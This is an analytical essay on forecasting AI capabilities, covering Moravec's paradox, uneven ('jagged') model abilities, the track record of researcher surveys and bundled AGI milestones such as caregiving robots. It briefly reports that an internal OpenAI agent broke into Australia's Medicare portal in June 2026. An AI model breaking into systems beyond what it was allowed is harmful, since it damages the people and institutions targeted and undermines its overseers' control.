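For forecasting, the cause of the common factor matters more than its exact size. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible causes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because developers have the money to work on all of them at once. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in a deep world, a high mathematics score is evidence about abilities that nobody has trained or tested,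 including dangerous ones. In a contingent world, it is evidence only about abilities that developers were also working on.

The institute found a little evidence for the contingent world. After it removed the general factor, a weaker pattern still set Anthropic's Claude models apart. They were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits the company's focus on programming at the time.

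All these studies compare models with one another, but a model can beat its rivals at a task and still be far behind people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models at reasoning and programming when the test appeared in July, solved 3.5%. Only three people took the test, but they averaged 96.1% and the lowest score was 94.1%, so a larger group would hardly change the comparison.

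### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Robots still lag, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which they managed only 12% of real household tasks.

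Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, and the human brain is now so good at both that they seem easy. He called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He believed reasoning is not very difficult in itself and only seems so because people are still bad at it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts part of this but adds a condition. For evolution to have improved a skill much, the skill must be old and must also have made a large difference to survival or reproduction. He also argues that evolution improved the brain's design and the way it learns rather than storing the skills themselves, since the human genome contains far too little information to specify the brain's connections.

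Erdil's account also explains why people misjudge difficulty. They tend to call a task hard if the best people are much better at it than the typical person. Nearly everyone walks and recognises faces well, so these tasks seem easy, while ability at chess and mathematics varies enormously. When people choose a milestone because it seems hard, their choice mostly reflects how much humans vary in ability at the task, which has no obvious connection to how hard it is to build a machine that can do it.

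The availability of training data is a rival explanation. Developers can train a language model on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they have no comparable record of what hands feel and do. Erdil treats data as a second cause alongside evolution. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) separates the two so economists can test them. It uses variation in people's performance as a sign of evolutionary pressure and measures the abundance of data.

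We can't tell from language which explanation is better, because language evolved recently and there is also plenty of data for it. Vision is more informative. It is very old, so on Moravec's account it should have stayed hard for machines, but object recognition software improved dramatically around 2012, once researchers used graphics chips to train neural networks on large collections of labelled photographs. The puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* show that this success did not extend to everything people do with their eyes.

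How much reassurance a forecaster can take from clumsy robots depends on why they are clumsy. If the main obstacle is evolution's long head start, robots need better learning methods, and nobody can plan when those will arrive. If the main obstacle is a lack of data, a company with enough money can collect more, and robots may improve quickly.

### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he points out that nobody had properly tested it. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, with a measure of how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers instead think of the tasks that interest them, and he divides the possibilities into four groups:

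| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing noughts and crosses, judging how bright an image is | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, because programmers solve them easily. They also avoid tasks that are hard for both, because they make no progress on them. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so anyone who looks only at those will see a paradox even if human and machine difficulty are unrelated.

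Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Moravec had in mind 1970s programs that reasoned about stacking blocks, and these failed outside narrow settings with fixed rules. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan thinks the paradox has made people too alarmed about superhuman reasoning and too relaxed about robotics, where a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in vision.

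His argument about selection is convincing against the broad claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is weaker against Moravec's original statement, which compared intelligence tests and draughts with perception and movement. That statement was accurate about the computers of 1988. The argument also doesn't support Narayanan's separate prediction that AI will not become superhuman at open-ended reasoning, because that depends on what future systems can learn, not on the mistakes people made in choosing examples.

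The objection also doesn't make intuitive milestones reliable. People choose milestones from the same interesting tasks that Narayanan describes, and they particularly like feats that are hard for people and that machines might conceivably manage. Among those tasks, how hard a task is for people can be a misleading guide to how hard it is for machines, even if it works tolerably well for tasks in general.

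### Whether models fail where people expect

A fairer test fixes a set of questions first and then measures how hard each one is for people and for models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues did this with 32 models from three families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. They surveyed people about how likely an average person would be to fail each question, and used the answers to rate its difficulty for people from 0 to 100.

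Models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard, which is evidence against a general paradox. But they also failed at some very easy ones. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, and it had a nearly error-free range only in science. Users could not safely assume that a model that had correctly added two fifty-digit numbers would also get 3,913 plus 92 right.

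Zhou and colleagues also found that the earliest models often failed to give any usable answer, while larger models trained to follow instructions nearly always answered, but many of their answers were plausible and wrong. People asked to check the answers often accepted the wrong ones. The newest model in the study dates from 2023, and the researchers left out systems that use tools or reason at length, as the leading ones now do.

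Studies of newer systems find a similar pattern on different tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer tasks and measures human difficulty by the time a person would need. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of those that would take less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy. Selection may explain part of this mismatch, because benchmark designers have little reason to include tasks that agents already do well.

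*CogToM* (2026) tests whether models can work out what people think, want and perceive. Models and human experts mostly found the same kinds of question clear or unclear, but on some kinds the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models averaged between 30% and 80%. The models did worst on questions about what someone can perceive. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave models tasks that economists use to make volunteers work. The models added numbers perfectly but had trouble counting zeros, a task economists consider less demanding.

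*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools studies in which models graded pupils' short written answers. Models were not reliably worse at grading the questions on which human graders disagreed. Such disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard a question is for people to grade, however, because it may come from a vague marking scheme.

A task that takes a skilled person many hours will probably be hard for an AI agent too, at least until agents improve generally. Forecasters can conclude much less from a task being easy for people, so a model's failure at such a task offers little reassurance that it will also fail at tasks people find harder.

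Specific weaknesses in AI systems also go out of date. Margondai and colleagues describe GAIA, a set of questions meant to be simple for people. When GAIA was released in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with added tools scored 15%, but later systems have closed much of the gap.

### What people infer from one answer

Most people never see these studies and judge a model by the few answers they have seen it give. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such judgements. They recruited people online and asked each to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

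With randomly chosen pairs of questions, people usually did not change their estimate. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy learns little about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates and showed participants more of those. The small model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. An error on an easy question was especially likely to lower their confidence on a hard one.

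Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how a better model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But users who notice that the first can do only arithmetic will use it only for that, and its answers will always be right. Users of the second may reasonably conclude that it can do mathematics. If they then give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong.

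To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers simulated people's expectations of eight models and compared these expectations with the models' actual answers. When a missed opportunity and an unexpected error were treated as equally bad, GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. The researchers also considered a user who would rely on a model only when she was at least 99% sure of it, which makes an error 99 times as bad for her as a missed opportunity. For this user, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, with 0.392. GPT-4's good answers had raised expectations for questions that it then got wrong.

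The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is very small, and the expectations came from a simulation rather than from people who had used these models, so the result is weak evidence that small models are safer. It better supports the claim that greater ability does not automatically make a system easier to predict, because GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, lost its large lead once errors counted heavily. People have had years to get used to language models since the study, so their expectations may have improved.

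Asking models what people find hard does not yet work well either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested whether models could predict which exam questions students would find hard. The correlation with students' actual difficulties was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results, and the advanced models tended to overestimate what students could do.

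### Gans's model of jaggedness

Researchers call this kind of uneven ability jaggedness. A jagged system has strong and weak spots that do not fall where a person's would. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a mathematical account of why a good average can hide them. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes three main assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
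- The correct answer wanders randomly along the line, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may have very different answers.
- The system knows the correct answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length, and estimates everything between two known points by drawing a straight line from one to the other.

For a task at distance *d* into a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. It is zero at both ends of the gap, peaks at *X*/4 in the middle, and averages *X*/6. The average squared error is therefore larger in long gaps, which also contain more of the tasks.

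Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The spans average 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The effect is larger when the known points are randomly scattered. If λ is the density of known points, the average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, which doubles the expected error from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ).

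An average can also make two different systems look the same. A bridge with only 5-metre spans has the same average span as Gans's bridge, but its largest error is 1.25, compared with 2 in the middle of an 8-metre span. A forecaster who sees a system pass a milestone learns that it is good at one point on the line, but not how far away the next known point is.

Gans represents progress as an increase in λ. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the expected error, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans. Average scores can therefore keep rising while users still encounter surprising failures.

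Gans chose these assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable and did not fit the model to data. Known points are equally dense everywhere on his line, so the model can't explain why a whole area such as perception lags behind, although he suggests letting the density vary. Some evidence suggests that unevenness persists as language models improve. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of language models for as many ideas as they could produce on each of 155 scientific questions. Models that scored higher on general creativity tended to score higher on scientific creativity (a correlation of 0.76). Yet the stronger models, which dated from early 2025 or before, varied more from question to question than the weak ones, producing many ideas for some questions and very few for others.

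A small experiment suggests one way that gaps arise. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained tiny neural networks on a game in which each board has five totals but only the first affects what happens next. A person who had learned to add up the first column could add up the others. Tsiokos could read the first total from the networks' internal states with 97 to 98% accuracy, but the other four with only 5 to 10%. The networks' average error was extremely low, but they still failed badly on some sequences he built to test them. Nobody knows whether large language models learn in the same selective way.

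How much protection the gaps offer depends on who uses the system. Gans compares a user who can't see the gaps with one who can. If neither will accept a span longer than 6 metres, the user who can't see the gaps has to stay off the bridge, since the average span she would meet is 6.8 metres. The other user takes the 2-metre spans and avoids the rest. In the model, a user who can see the gaps always gets some benefit from the system, however few points it knows.

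A hacker who can test an attack on his own copy of the target's software is in much the same position as the second user. He can discard the attempts that fail, so it makes little difference to him that the system can't count loops. A system that carries out a long plan alone has to complete every step. If it succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, it completes the plan only about 35% of the time, unless it can notice its mistakes and try again.

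## How milestone forecasts have fared, and how bundling distorts them

Machine learning researchers have been forecasting when AI will reach various milestones since 2016, and enough of those dates have passed to check their accuracy. As of early 2023, the forecasts were only slightly more accurate than answering "50%" to every question. The dates for mathematics have since proved decades too late, while those for some manual tasks were too early. Forecasts for AI as a whole are even harder to use as forecasts of danger, because the questions combine abilities that will probably arrive years apart.

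### Four surveys of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first of these surveys, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. All of them had recently published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* drew its main sample of 296 from the same two conferences. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in 2023 to researchers who had published at six venues, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated this as the most recent large survey.

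The surveys give these dates for a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at everything:

| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The milestone in the 2019 question was a little easier than the others, since machines had to beat the typical worker at only 90% of paid tasks.

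The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Most researchers evidently had not foreseen the advance that changed their minds. Their dates for individual feats changed much less, moving only one year closer on average across the 32 feats in both surveys.

These dates also depend on how the survey teams combined the answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which a feat had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The teams fitted a curve to each person's points, then combined the curves. Averaging the curves from the 2016 survey gives early 2025 as the date for mastering all Atari video games. The 2019 team preferred to take the median of the numbers that describe each curve's shape, which gives late 2033 from the same answers.

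### Which feats came early and which came late

The next table uses the original 2016 method. Each date is the point at which the researchers saw a 50% chance.

| Feat | 2016 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not reached by 2022 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | A program beat top professionals in July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Missed |
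| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | Mid-2022 | A program reached the top 0.15% of players in 2019, but did not beat the very best |
| Build any LEGO set with a general-purpose robot | Late 2024 | Missed |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | March 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | Early 2026 | By about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2025 |

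The 2016 survey asked when each feat would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could manage it within a year if it chose to. That makes some of the forecasts hard to disprove. For example, most winners of the Angry Birds contest were academic teams with modest computing power, and nobody knows what a large company could have done. The 2019 survey asked when a feat would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check.

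By a strict count, the 2016 answers implied that machines would achieve about four of the feats in the 2019 comparison by January 2022. Machines had achieved two, poker and Atari, a shortfall that chance could explain. A year later, Levermore (2023) included all the feats and counted more generously. He judged that the researchers had expected nine by then and that ten had been achieved.

Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average of

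(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the feat happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore calls this fairly good, but it is not far from the score for always answering 50%. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. So they were not consistently too early or too late. Several verdicts were matters of judgement, though, and changing two of them was enough to move the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

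A good average can hide large errors in opposite directions. The researchers were too optimistic about laundry. In 2016 they expected that milestone in five or six years. In 2019, nineteen researchers gave a median of ten years, and in 2023 researchers still expected it within ten years.

Their error on mathematics was far larger and in the other direction. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, where the top human score was 90. The 2016 forecast was about 25 years too late. Researchers had begun to correct it by 2019, when they brought their date for the Putnam forward by 29 years.

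People chosen for their skill at forecasting did no better on mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on questions about politics and economics. The superforecasters' answers implied a 2.3% chance that, by 2025, AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics contest for school pupils. The experts' answers implied an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

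Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models. Across those tests and the olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill, although four results from one period of rapid progress are a small sample.

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 17 years before a robot could install the wiring in a new house. In 2016, they had also expected manual work to come before hard mathematics, dating laundry and LEGO decades before the Putnam. But robots missed both dates, and AI reached the Putnam milestone about 25 years early, which is closer to what Moravec's paradox would suggest.

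In 2025, experts still disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing expert panel put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

One feat in the 2019 survey bears directly on hacking. Twelve respondents estimated when a machine-learning system would find a serious flaw in widely used software, mainly by reading its code. Their median was six years, or 2025, and Google's Big Sleep system found such a flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024. The forecast was good, but the twelve answers ranged from zero to 30 years, so luck may have played a part.

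The 2019 team also checked whether researchers who expected the feats early expected human-level AI early too, and found no significant correlation. Each person gave dates for only three feats, so the team could have missed a weak correlation. But if researchers saw these feats as steps towards general AI, those who expected the feats sooner should have expected general AI sooner as well.

### Two names for nearly the same event

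In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace's teams used two definitions of the moment when machines overtake people. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

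An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can also do every occupation better. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast for full automation was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 forecast for high-level machine intelligence. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

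Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The word "occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

The order of the questions may matter most. Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. If so, the questions changed how much attention respondents paid to the jobs that would take longest to automate.

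The most common category among the jobs they named was "computer and mathematical" work, with 91 mentions, compared with 56 for doctors, nurses and other health practitioners. Many AI researchers evidently thought that work like their own would be automated last. In 2016, those who had studied in Europe gave a median forecast of 80 years until a machine could replace an AI researcher, and those who had studied in North America gave 124 years. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development the month before, under human supervision. Automating AI research is one of the dangerous capabilities, and people who expected it last had little reason to watch for it.

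A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half estimated the chance of this happening by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

A newspaper can therefore accurately quote either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey. The early end of the forecasts depends less on the definition. Researchers in 2023 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years compared with the 69 between 2047 and 2116. These earlier dates are also more relevant to decisions about precautions.

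### A bundle is as late as its slowest part

A bundled milestone counts as reached only when several different abilities are all present, so its date is the date of the slowest one. If the abilities develop independently, the chance of having them all by a given year is the product of the separate chances:

P(bundle) = P(first part) × P(second part) × …

Suppose a definition of AGI has a mental part and a robotic part. A forecaster thinks AI has an 80% chance of managing the mental part by 2030 and a 20% chance of managing the robotic part. If the two are independent, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. A reader worried about cyberattacks, which need only the mental part, would underestimate the danger by a factor of five if she took 16% as its probability.

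The parts probably aren't fully independent, since better AI helps engineers build better robots. But a bundle can't be more likely than its least likely part. Even if every future with capable robots also had the mental part, the chance of AGI would be only 20%, and she would still be off by a factor of four.

Bundling also makes the AGI forecast more sensitive to progress in robotics than to progress on the ability she fears. If researchers completed the mental part tomorrow, that ability would go from 80% likely to certain, but the AGI forecast would rise only from 16% to 20%. If a breakthrough in robotics raised the chance of the robotic part from 20% to 40%, the AGI forecast would rise from 16% to 32%, although the risk of cyberattacks would be no higher.

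The forecast still gives her a minimum probability for each part, because each part must be at least as likely as the whole. A 16% chance of AGI by 2030 means at least a 16% chance of the mental part by then. She should also look for a separate forecast of the part she cares about.

The more tasks a milestone requires AI to do, the more its forecast date depends on the last few. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems would be able to do various shares of paid human work. The median forecasts for a 50% chance were 10 years for half of all tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. By these medians, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey thought AI would never reach 99%.

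Metaculus, the forecasting site, has a well-known question about AGI that bundles four tests. A single system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, a broad academic exam, and average 90% overall
- solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview
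- control a robot that assembles a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from instructions written for people.

Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

If the four tests were independent and equally hard, each would need an 84% chance of success by 2033 for the whole bundle to have a 50% chance, since 0.84<sup>4</sup> is about 0.5. But they are not equally hard. Language models were already close to the required average on MMLU by 2024, so the model car or the long Turing test probably determines the date, though the published forecast doesn't show which. A system can break into a bank's computers without being able to build a model car, so someone worried about such attacks should expect the necessary abilities well before the bundle's date.

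Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which leaves out the robot but requires the system to learn Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game, in less than 100 hours of play. A company building AI for office work has little reason to try this. As with Angry Birds, a bundle can stay incomplete because nobody has worked on one of its parts.

Limiting the question to a few tests also distorts the forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site needs tests that someone can check, and passing four tests is much easier than doing everything a person can do. The Metaculus date is therefore probably too early for AGI in the broad sense, even though it is too late for dangers that don't require a robot.

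For some dangers, a milestone that bundles several capabilities is the right one to forecast. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's self-sufficiency milestone, the point at which AI systems could keep themselves running without people, includes physical work because the danger depends on it.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that putting a date on AGI is a mistake. In their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as the goal of the Manhattan Project because observers could see whether the bomb had worked and because it had immediate consequences.

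They argue that AGI has neither property. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, some commentators declared that AGI had arrived, others disagreed, and no test could show who was right. The arrival of AGI also would not transform the economy at once, because businesses take years or decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also separate what a system can do from the power people give it, and they think the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on that power.

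Machine translation and the Turing test support their first point, since observers never agreed on when either milestone was reached. Their second point is stronger for economic effects than for danger because, as Sarma and colleagues note, a dangerous capability can have serious consequences before many people use it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 was an internal system, so it did harm without businesses having adopted it.

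Sarma and colleagues consider a related objection, that AI's abilities are too uneven for AGI to be a coherent thing to forecast. They reply that the definition stays coherent if AGI means doing all tasks at the level of a human expert. An uneven system reaches AGI only when its weakest ability reaches that level.

This reply is correct, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who could accept the definition and still say that nobody would notice when AGI arrived or feel its effects immediately. The definition also makes AGI the largest possible bundle, with a date set by the task that is hardest for machines. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a system that beats people in 80% of areas may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the remaining 20%. They also say that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI on any definition.

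Averaging scores across abilities shows progress even when one ability lags behind. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed such an average in 2025, using ten areas of ability taken from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and perception. On their scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst weaknesses. But an average combines the areas that matter for a particular danger with those that don't. A system could gain ten points by remembering its users better without becoming more capable of designing a pathogen.

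## Care of babies and old people as a test of AI

The only physical task in the Metaculus definition of AGI is building a model car, which stays still while the robot works on it. The hardest physical tests anyone has proposed involve looking after a person. In a caregiving test, a robot has to look after a baby, a child or a frail adult as well as a trusted person would. This is a bundled milestone because it requires strength, touch, conversation and judgement at the same time. People have proposed these tests for various purposes, but none proposed them as a measure of danger.

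### From coffee to nappies

An earlier test of this kind was making a cup of coffee, which Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, told a Brazilian technology magazine in 2007 that no robot would ever do. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes his reasons. People spend 10 or 20 years learning the skills this takes, such as walking through an unfamiliar house, going the wrong way, finding the kitchen and recognising a coffee machine. Wozniak thought that nobody could program all this and that a machine would have to learn it by watching people.

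A participant at a later meeting on routes to AGI turned the remark into the "Wozniak Test". Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives the rules. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose owner has no special knowledge of robotics. It has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen, make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The proposal concedes that programmers could write most of the necessary skills by hand. But anyone who only wanted coffee would build a coffee maker into the robot, so the only economical way to pass is to build a machine that can learn household chores in general. People had made a similar assumption about chess before IBM found a narrow method that was worth the cost.

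Wozniak later treated the feat as a challenge rather than an impossibility. Assembly Magazine reports that he invited inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee, and suggested it as a goal for a 15-year-old.

Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* calls the coffee test a special case of a 2005 proposal by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wanted to replace the Turing test with tests of the jobs people do for a living. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, chose two such jobs. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), he complained that "stupid chat bots" had done well on Turing's test and said he wanted a much broader one.

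Brooks's first candidate for a test of general competence is an eldercare worker, a robot that lives for ten or twenty years with an ageing man called Rodney. It cleans, cooks, fetches things from high shelves, steadies him in the bathroom and eventually lifts him. It has to tell relatives from friends and strangers, and know when to whisper to his daughter that he is cranky today and why. It also manages its own battery, software updates and cloud accounts, and may have to work out how to pay its bills if Rodney's finances are in disarray. The second candidate is a planner without a body, which designs a hospital's dialysis ward as if no one had built one before, then discusses the plan with the people who asked for it.

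The futurist Thomas Frey proposed a "Diaper Test" in *The Turing Test for Humanoid Robots*. In his scenario, an exhausted mother is changing her two-month-old son at two in the morning when he kicks and spreads the mess to the table, the floor and her shirt. A robot cleans him, changes him and hums him towards sleep. Frey chose this task because it combines delicate movement, unpredictable mess, a baby who won't cooperate and the need to soothe him. He expected a robot that could do it to sell like the iPhone.

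In a later column, Frey made it a test of whether the robotics industry has earned people's trust. A robot passes if a parent who has watched it work with her child at home would leave the room without hesitation. He wrote that the industry was not close to passing, and that nurses, hospice workers and home health aides should decide when a robot has passed.

A parent's trust is a doubtful standard for passing the test. An exhausted parent badly wants to believe in the robot, and it might win her confidence with a soothing voice even if its hands were clumsy, much as GPT-4.5 passed for a person mainly through its style. She also sees too few diaper changes to judge, since a robot that injured a baby once in a thousand changes would probably look perfect for weeks. Frey's professional judges would know better what to look for, but they would also need to watch for a long time.

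### How a chore becomes a reassurance

Wozniak generalized from coffee to AI as a whole, saying in the same interview, "We will never ever have artificial intelligence." He added that a pet is smarter than any computer, seventeen years before LeCun's remark about house cats.

A Charcoal Design post asked whether we will never see robots that can do basic chores, "let alone outsmart us". The phrase "let alone" implies that machines will do chores before they outsmart people. The post did not accept this, because a dog is far better than any computer at getting around in the world but will never learn chess. It still predicted that machines would match a dog's skills before they could create new knowledge. So far, the order has been closer to the reverse.

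Wozniak doubted that AI would ever arrive, which is a slightly different claim from saying that dangerous AI must be far off. Published arguments for the second claim based on the care of babies or old people are hard to find, though people seem to make them in conversation.

Neither Brooks nor Frey makes this argument. Brooks does mock people who fear superintelligence, writing that he had given both his imaginary workers plenty of opportunity to kill, to satisfy "the insatiable cravings of the Super Intelligence alarmists". But when he argues that human-level AI is distant, he cites at least a hundred missing discoveries, many of which have nothing to do with hands. Frey worries that companies will put robots into nurseries and hospitals too soon. He treats a robot's failure as a reason to be more careful with that robot, and draws no conclusion from it about AI in general.

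### Getting a frail man out of bed

Brooks emphasizes getting in and out of bed, because people who can no longer do it alone often have to leave their homes. A robot that helped them every morning and evening might postpone the move for years. Suppose one such person is an 85-year-old man who is unsteady on his feet and starting to lose words.

The robot first has to see which lump under the duvet is a knee and whether a slipper is lying where he will step. Brooks estimated in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* that human vision relies on perhaps a hundred tricks that machines lacked in 2018. One is colour constancy, which lets people see a jumper as red in both lamplight and daylight, even though the light reaching the eye differs. Image software has improved greatly since then, and a current model can name most of what is in a photograph of the room. But at the end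 of 2025 leading models were still poor at reasoning about physical space, which a robot must do to work out where the knee is.

The man then asks for "the red thing, over there". Brooks expected this to be hard, and thought the robot would have to learn how this particular man describes things when he can't find the noun. Today's language models handle it well. They can guess the missing word from context, ask a short question if they are unsure, and answer in words he can follow.

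Lifting an old man is a robotics problem, and language models help very little with it. Brooks listed "humans to be put to bed" alongside cloth and meat as floppy things that robots could not handle. A man is harder to handle than cloth because he also moves on his own. He may push up too early, go limp or grab the robot's arm, and the robot has a fraction of a second to choose a movement that works and doesn't frighten him. A language model can generate the instruction to support his shoulders, but that instruction doesn't specify where or how hard to press as his weight shifts.

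Once the robot's hands are behind his back, its head cameras can't see them, so it needs touch to detect that he is slipping. The hardware for this is improving. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that has touch sensors and cameras in its hands and can pick out single pills. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the hands of NEO, 1X's home robot, can sense touch, control their force and resist water, which would be useful during a nappy change. Vargas adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

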